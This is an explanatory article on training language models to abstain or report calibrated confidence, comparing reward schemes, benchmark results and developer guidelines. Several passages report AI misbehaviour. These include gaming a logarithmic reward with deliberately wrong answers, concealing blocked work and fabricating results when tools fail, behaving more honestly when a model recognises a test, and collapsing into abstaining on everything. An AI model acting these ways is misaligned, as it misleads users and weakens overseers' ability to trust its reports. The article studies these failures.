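| None (before training) | 31% | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 44% | 0.46 |
| Brier score only | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 66% | 0.07 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score alone was almost perfectly calibrated and left 83% of the questions unanswered.

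Adding a point for a right answer fixes this. If c is the model's stated confidence, the reward is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model that states its real confidence p earns p² on average, so it gets the highest reward by finding the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. In the comparison, this reward surprisingly produced more right answers than rewarding correctness alone, but that may have more to do with how the particular training runs went than with any advantage of the reward.

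The combined reward is also closely related to the threshold test. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward equals twice a model's average score over all possible thresholds, if a right answer at threshold t earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t (Kalai's scoring multiplied by 1 − t). A model that says it is 70% sure is graded as if it had taken the test at every threshold and answered whenever the threshold was below 70%.

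### From scoring rule to training method

The methods all use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This works like training on human ratings, except that a program scores each reply against a known answer. The methods differ mainly in the scores they assign.

| Method | What the model produces | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | An answer or an abstention | 1 | −1 | 0 |
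| ERT | The same, given a threshold t | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |
| RLCR | An answer and a confidence c | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | – |
| RLEC | An answer or an abstention, given t | (1 − t)^b | −t(1 − t)^(b − 1) | 0 |

RLCR, which Mehul Damani and others introduced in 2025, uses the combined reward just described. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why they chose the Brier score over a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper but has no upper limit. With that penalty, a model that is unsure of its answer can earn a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting almost no confidence in it.

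TruthRL has a fixed penalty of 1, so it teaches the model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold suits film trivia better than medicine. Changing the scores moves the threshold, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. But each setting produces a different model, so a company that wanted three levels of caution would have to train three models.

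ERT was an attempt to train one model for every threshold by putting a randomly chosen threshold, t, in each question. But the model hallucinated about as often whatever the threshold was, and some researchers concluded that one model can't learn so many degrees of caution.

He and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, found a more mundane explanation in the training arithmetic. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question, six abstentions and two wrong answers. Each wrong answer scores −1 with a threshold of 0.5 and −9 with a threshold of 0.9. The usual algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each reply, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Raising the threshold makes both the penalty and the spread nine times as large, so after the division a wrong answer counts as −1.73 and an abstention as +0.58 in both cases. The larger penalty therefore doesn't train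 the model to avoid errors any more strongly.

In their own method, RLEC, He and colleagues leave out the division. The penalty then grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate the training. To prevent this, they shrink all the scores at high thresholds by an amount that depends on b in the table. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, because holding it at 0 made the abstention rate swing wildly and holding it at 1 left the model unable to tell the thresholds apart.

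The researchers used RLEC to train two open models from the Qwen3 family on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge question set. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model went from abstaining on about 19% of test questions to about 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or ERT hardly changed. When they had to answer every question, both RLEC models stayed within a percentage point of models trained only to be correct, so learning to abstain had not made them noticeably less able.

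### Silence, habitual doubt and unfamiliar facts

Those percentages imply that, out of 100 questions, the smaller model went from roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers to 41 right and 10 wrong. It lost about 14 right answers and avoided 16 wrong ones. That is a large improvement if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but only a slight one if the harm and good are equal. Unless the model can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, a high threshold will make it abstain on some questions it could have answered.

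Training can also go too far and teach a model to abstain on every question. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they all score zero, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. Once the model always abstains, it no longer produces correct answers that training could reward, even on questions it could have answered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse. He et al. found that groups with identical scores became the majority as training went on, although their model did not collapse.

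A subtler failure is expressing the same doubt about every answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and says "60%" after every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which answers to check. A model that said 95% on half the questions and 25% on the other half, and was right at those rates, would be much more useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two, with an average loss of 0.24 for the first model and 0.12 for the second. But a model can also improve its Brier score a great deal just by becoming less sure of everything.

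The comparison of rewards suggests that this is mostly what happened there. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time before training and 62% of the time after training with the combined reward. The model had stopped overstating its confidence, but it was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its abstentions were more discriminating than its stated confidence. It left 0.5% of the easy questions unanswered, 10% of the medium ones and 22% of the hard ones.

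He and colleagues' results show where calibration carries over to new material and where it doesn't. For each set of questions, they measured how far the accuracy of a model's answers fell short of the threshold it had been told to meet, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. These are the results for their larger model, in percentage points:

| Questions | Right if it has to answer | Shortfall: trained for correctness | Shortfall: RLCR | Shortfall: RLEC |
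|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 67% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27% | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 77% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 47% | 10.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Expert knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 20% | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 8% | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |

A model that got every answer wrong would have a shortfall of 45, so on the short factual questions both methods failed almost completely. Training made the RLEC model abstain on many more of these questions, but its remaining answers were nearly always wrong.

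A likely explanation for this is that working through a mathematics problem gives a model evidence about whether it has succeeded, while a half-remembered date comes with no working, so the model may be unable to tell a wrong date from a right one. If so, these methods are weakest on the kind of questions that lead models to invent birthdays and dissertation titles. Difficulty alone can't explain the result, because the same model could solve only 27% of the competition problems and still met every threshold on them. Nor can the newness of the subject alone, because the training contained no science exams and the model did fairly well on those. However, both of He and colleagues' models are small by current standards, and larger ones may have better access to what they know.

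### Where the strongest models stand

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that separates errors from abstentions. Its factual questions cover business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to Kalai's scoring with a threshold of 0.5.

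Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 on a revised version, from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a net score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or answers partially on the other 9%. This comfortably passes a threshold of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the same answers would score about −29, which is worse than saying "I don't know" to every question. (Fable might abstain more if the instructions told it about the higher penalty.)

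Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Fable 5.2, so when the top-ranked model doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a false one more often than not. It misleads people less than earlier models mainly because it knows more. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for its predecessor, in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

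Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, does far better on this measure, with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But a model with almost no knowledge can also have a low rate if it abstains nearly all the time, so the rate is useful only alongside the share of right answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model at 1% on the older version of the benchmark.

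The benchmark also does not cover every kind of question an assistant should decline to answer. A model could do well on obscure facts and still invent an answer to a question that has none. AbstentionBench includes such questions.

Developers publish their own figures, which are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) looked at archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September. The early copies gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and one from later the same day gave 2%. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% between the same copies. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. The later numbers may well be more accurate, but outsiders had no way to check them. The 2% also cannot be compared with the 50% that Artificial Analysis found for the same model, because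 the Artificial Analysis rate leaves out every question the model got right.

### Obstacles that go unreported

Much of what people now ask AI models to do is carry out tasks rather than answer questions, and a model can fail at a task because a file is missing or a tool is broken. Reporting the problem is equivalent to saying "I don't know", while carrying on and handing over something that looks finished is equivalent to fabricating an answer.

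In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

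GeekPark's article reports that GPT-6 Astra concealed obstacles such as missing files in 11% of cases, compared with 22% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% for GPT-6.2 Sol. It also reports that when a search tool was broken, the rate of fabrication rose from 8% to 23%. OpenAI had already tested the previous model with a broken search tool, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists that test among those for deceptive interactions with users.

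Neither test shows why the models got worse. One plausible cause is that the reward depends on the finished product. If a grader sees only the report, a report that mentions a missing file looks worse than one that doesn't, just as a hedged answer looks worse than a plain one. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduce the omissions. So the models can evidently report obstacles when told to, and part of the problem is their default behavior.

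Real users may see more of these omissions than the tests suggest, because a model that recognizes a test of honesty may be more honest during the test than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

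Neither company wants this behavior. The RLCR reward puts replies in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec, if we count an abstention as zero and take "confident" to mean 95% sure and "hedged" to mean 60% sure:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | +1.00 |
| Hedged and right | +0.84 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.36 |
| Confident and wrong | −0.90 |

A developer could train a model directly on OpenAI's stated preferences wherever the correct answer is known. But OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much better each option is than the next, and those differences determine when a model should stop guessing.

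Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and express no more or less confidence than it has. The document also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who is honest about what she did and didn't do and how sure she is of her conclusions. This standard applies when Claude can't find a file as well as when it doesn't remember a date.

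The two documents differ more in emphasis than in substance. OpenAI ranks outcomes, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Anthropic describes a model that says what it believes, so a lucky guess stated with confidence is still a fault. A user couldn't tell from a single conversation which standard the assistant was following. Over many questions, both standards favor the same behavior, because a model that bluffs will also give more confident wrong answers. Neither document sets a numerical threshold, and Fable 5.2's score suggests that a model can fall short of full calibration even when its developer asks for it.

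### Giving users something to reward

Better training would reduce fabrications even if users never noticed. But a company will find it easier to keep its assistant honest if honesty also benefits the company, and users currently can't easily tell which assistants are honest.

A visible record of accuracy would help most. People in the betting game learned within a few questions when to believe an AI, because they saw whether each answer was right. Ordinary users don't see this, but someone else could check answers for them. Suppose an outside tester verified 200 of an assistant's replies about medicines and published the result as 180 right, 4 wrong and 16 abstentions. A user who saw this would know about as much as if she had checked all 200 herself, and a competitor with 184 right and 16 wrong would no longer look better for having answered everything. Each subject should have a separate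 record, since a model that is well calibrated in mathematics may be poorly calibrated on dates. The record should also come from someone other than the developer, for the reason that Fortune's archived copies illustrate.

Nahar's participants found abstentions more acceptable when they came with a reason, at least when abstentions were rare. The system should give a reason it can confirm. For example, the software can support "I searched three databases and found nothing" by showing the searches. But "My training data doesn't cover this" is a model's guess about itself, and may be no more reliable than Claude's account of how it adds.

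An assistant can often say something useful even when it can't give the exact answer. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know", and they describe the ideal reply as the most useful one that clears the confidence threshold. Suppose an assistant is 45% sure that Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001, 80% sure that he finished between 2000 and 2003, and 97% sure that he finished between 1995 and 2005. With a threshold of 75%, it should answer "between 2000 and 2003". Choosing an answer this way is better than stating a probability for every guess, which can become absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of an assistant that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

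When an assistant lacks a fact that the user could supply, it should ask. GPT-6.2 seems to have become worse at this too. GeekPark reports that the model's score on a mental health benchmark fell from 58.7% to 53.3% because it answered too readily instead of asking about the person's circumstances.

When neither a partial answer nor a clarifying question would help, the assistant can still suggest a next step, such as asking a pharmacist about a child's dose. The user could also set the confidence threshold herself. With RLEC, the threshold is part of the question's text, so in principle she could ask for answers only when the assistant is 95% sure, though she would hear "I don't know" more often.
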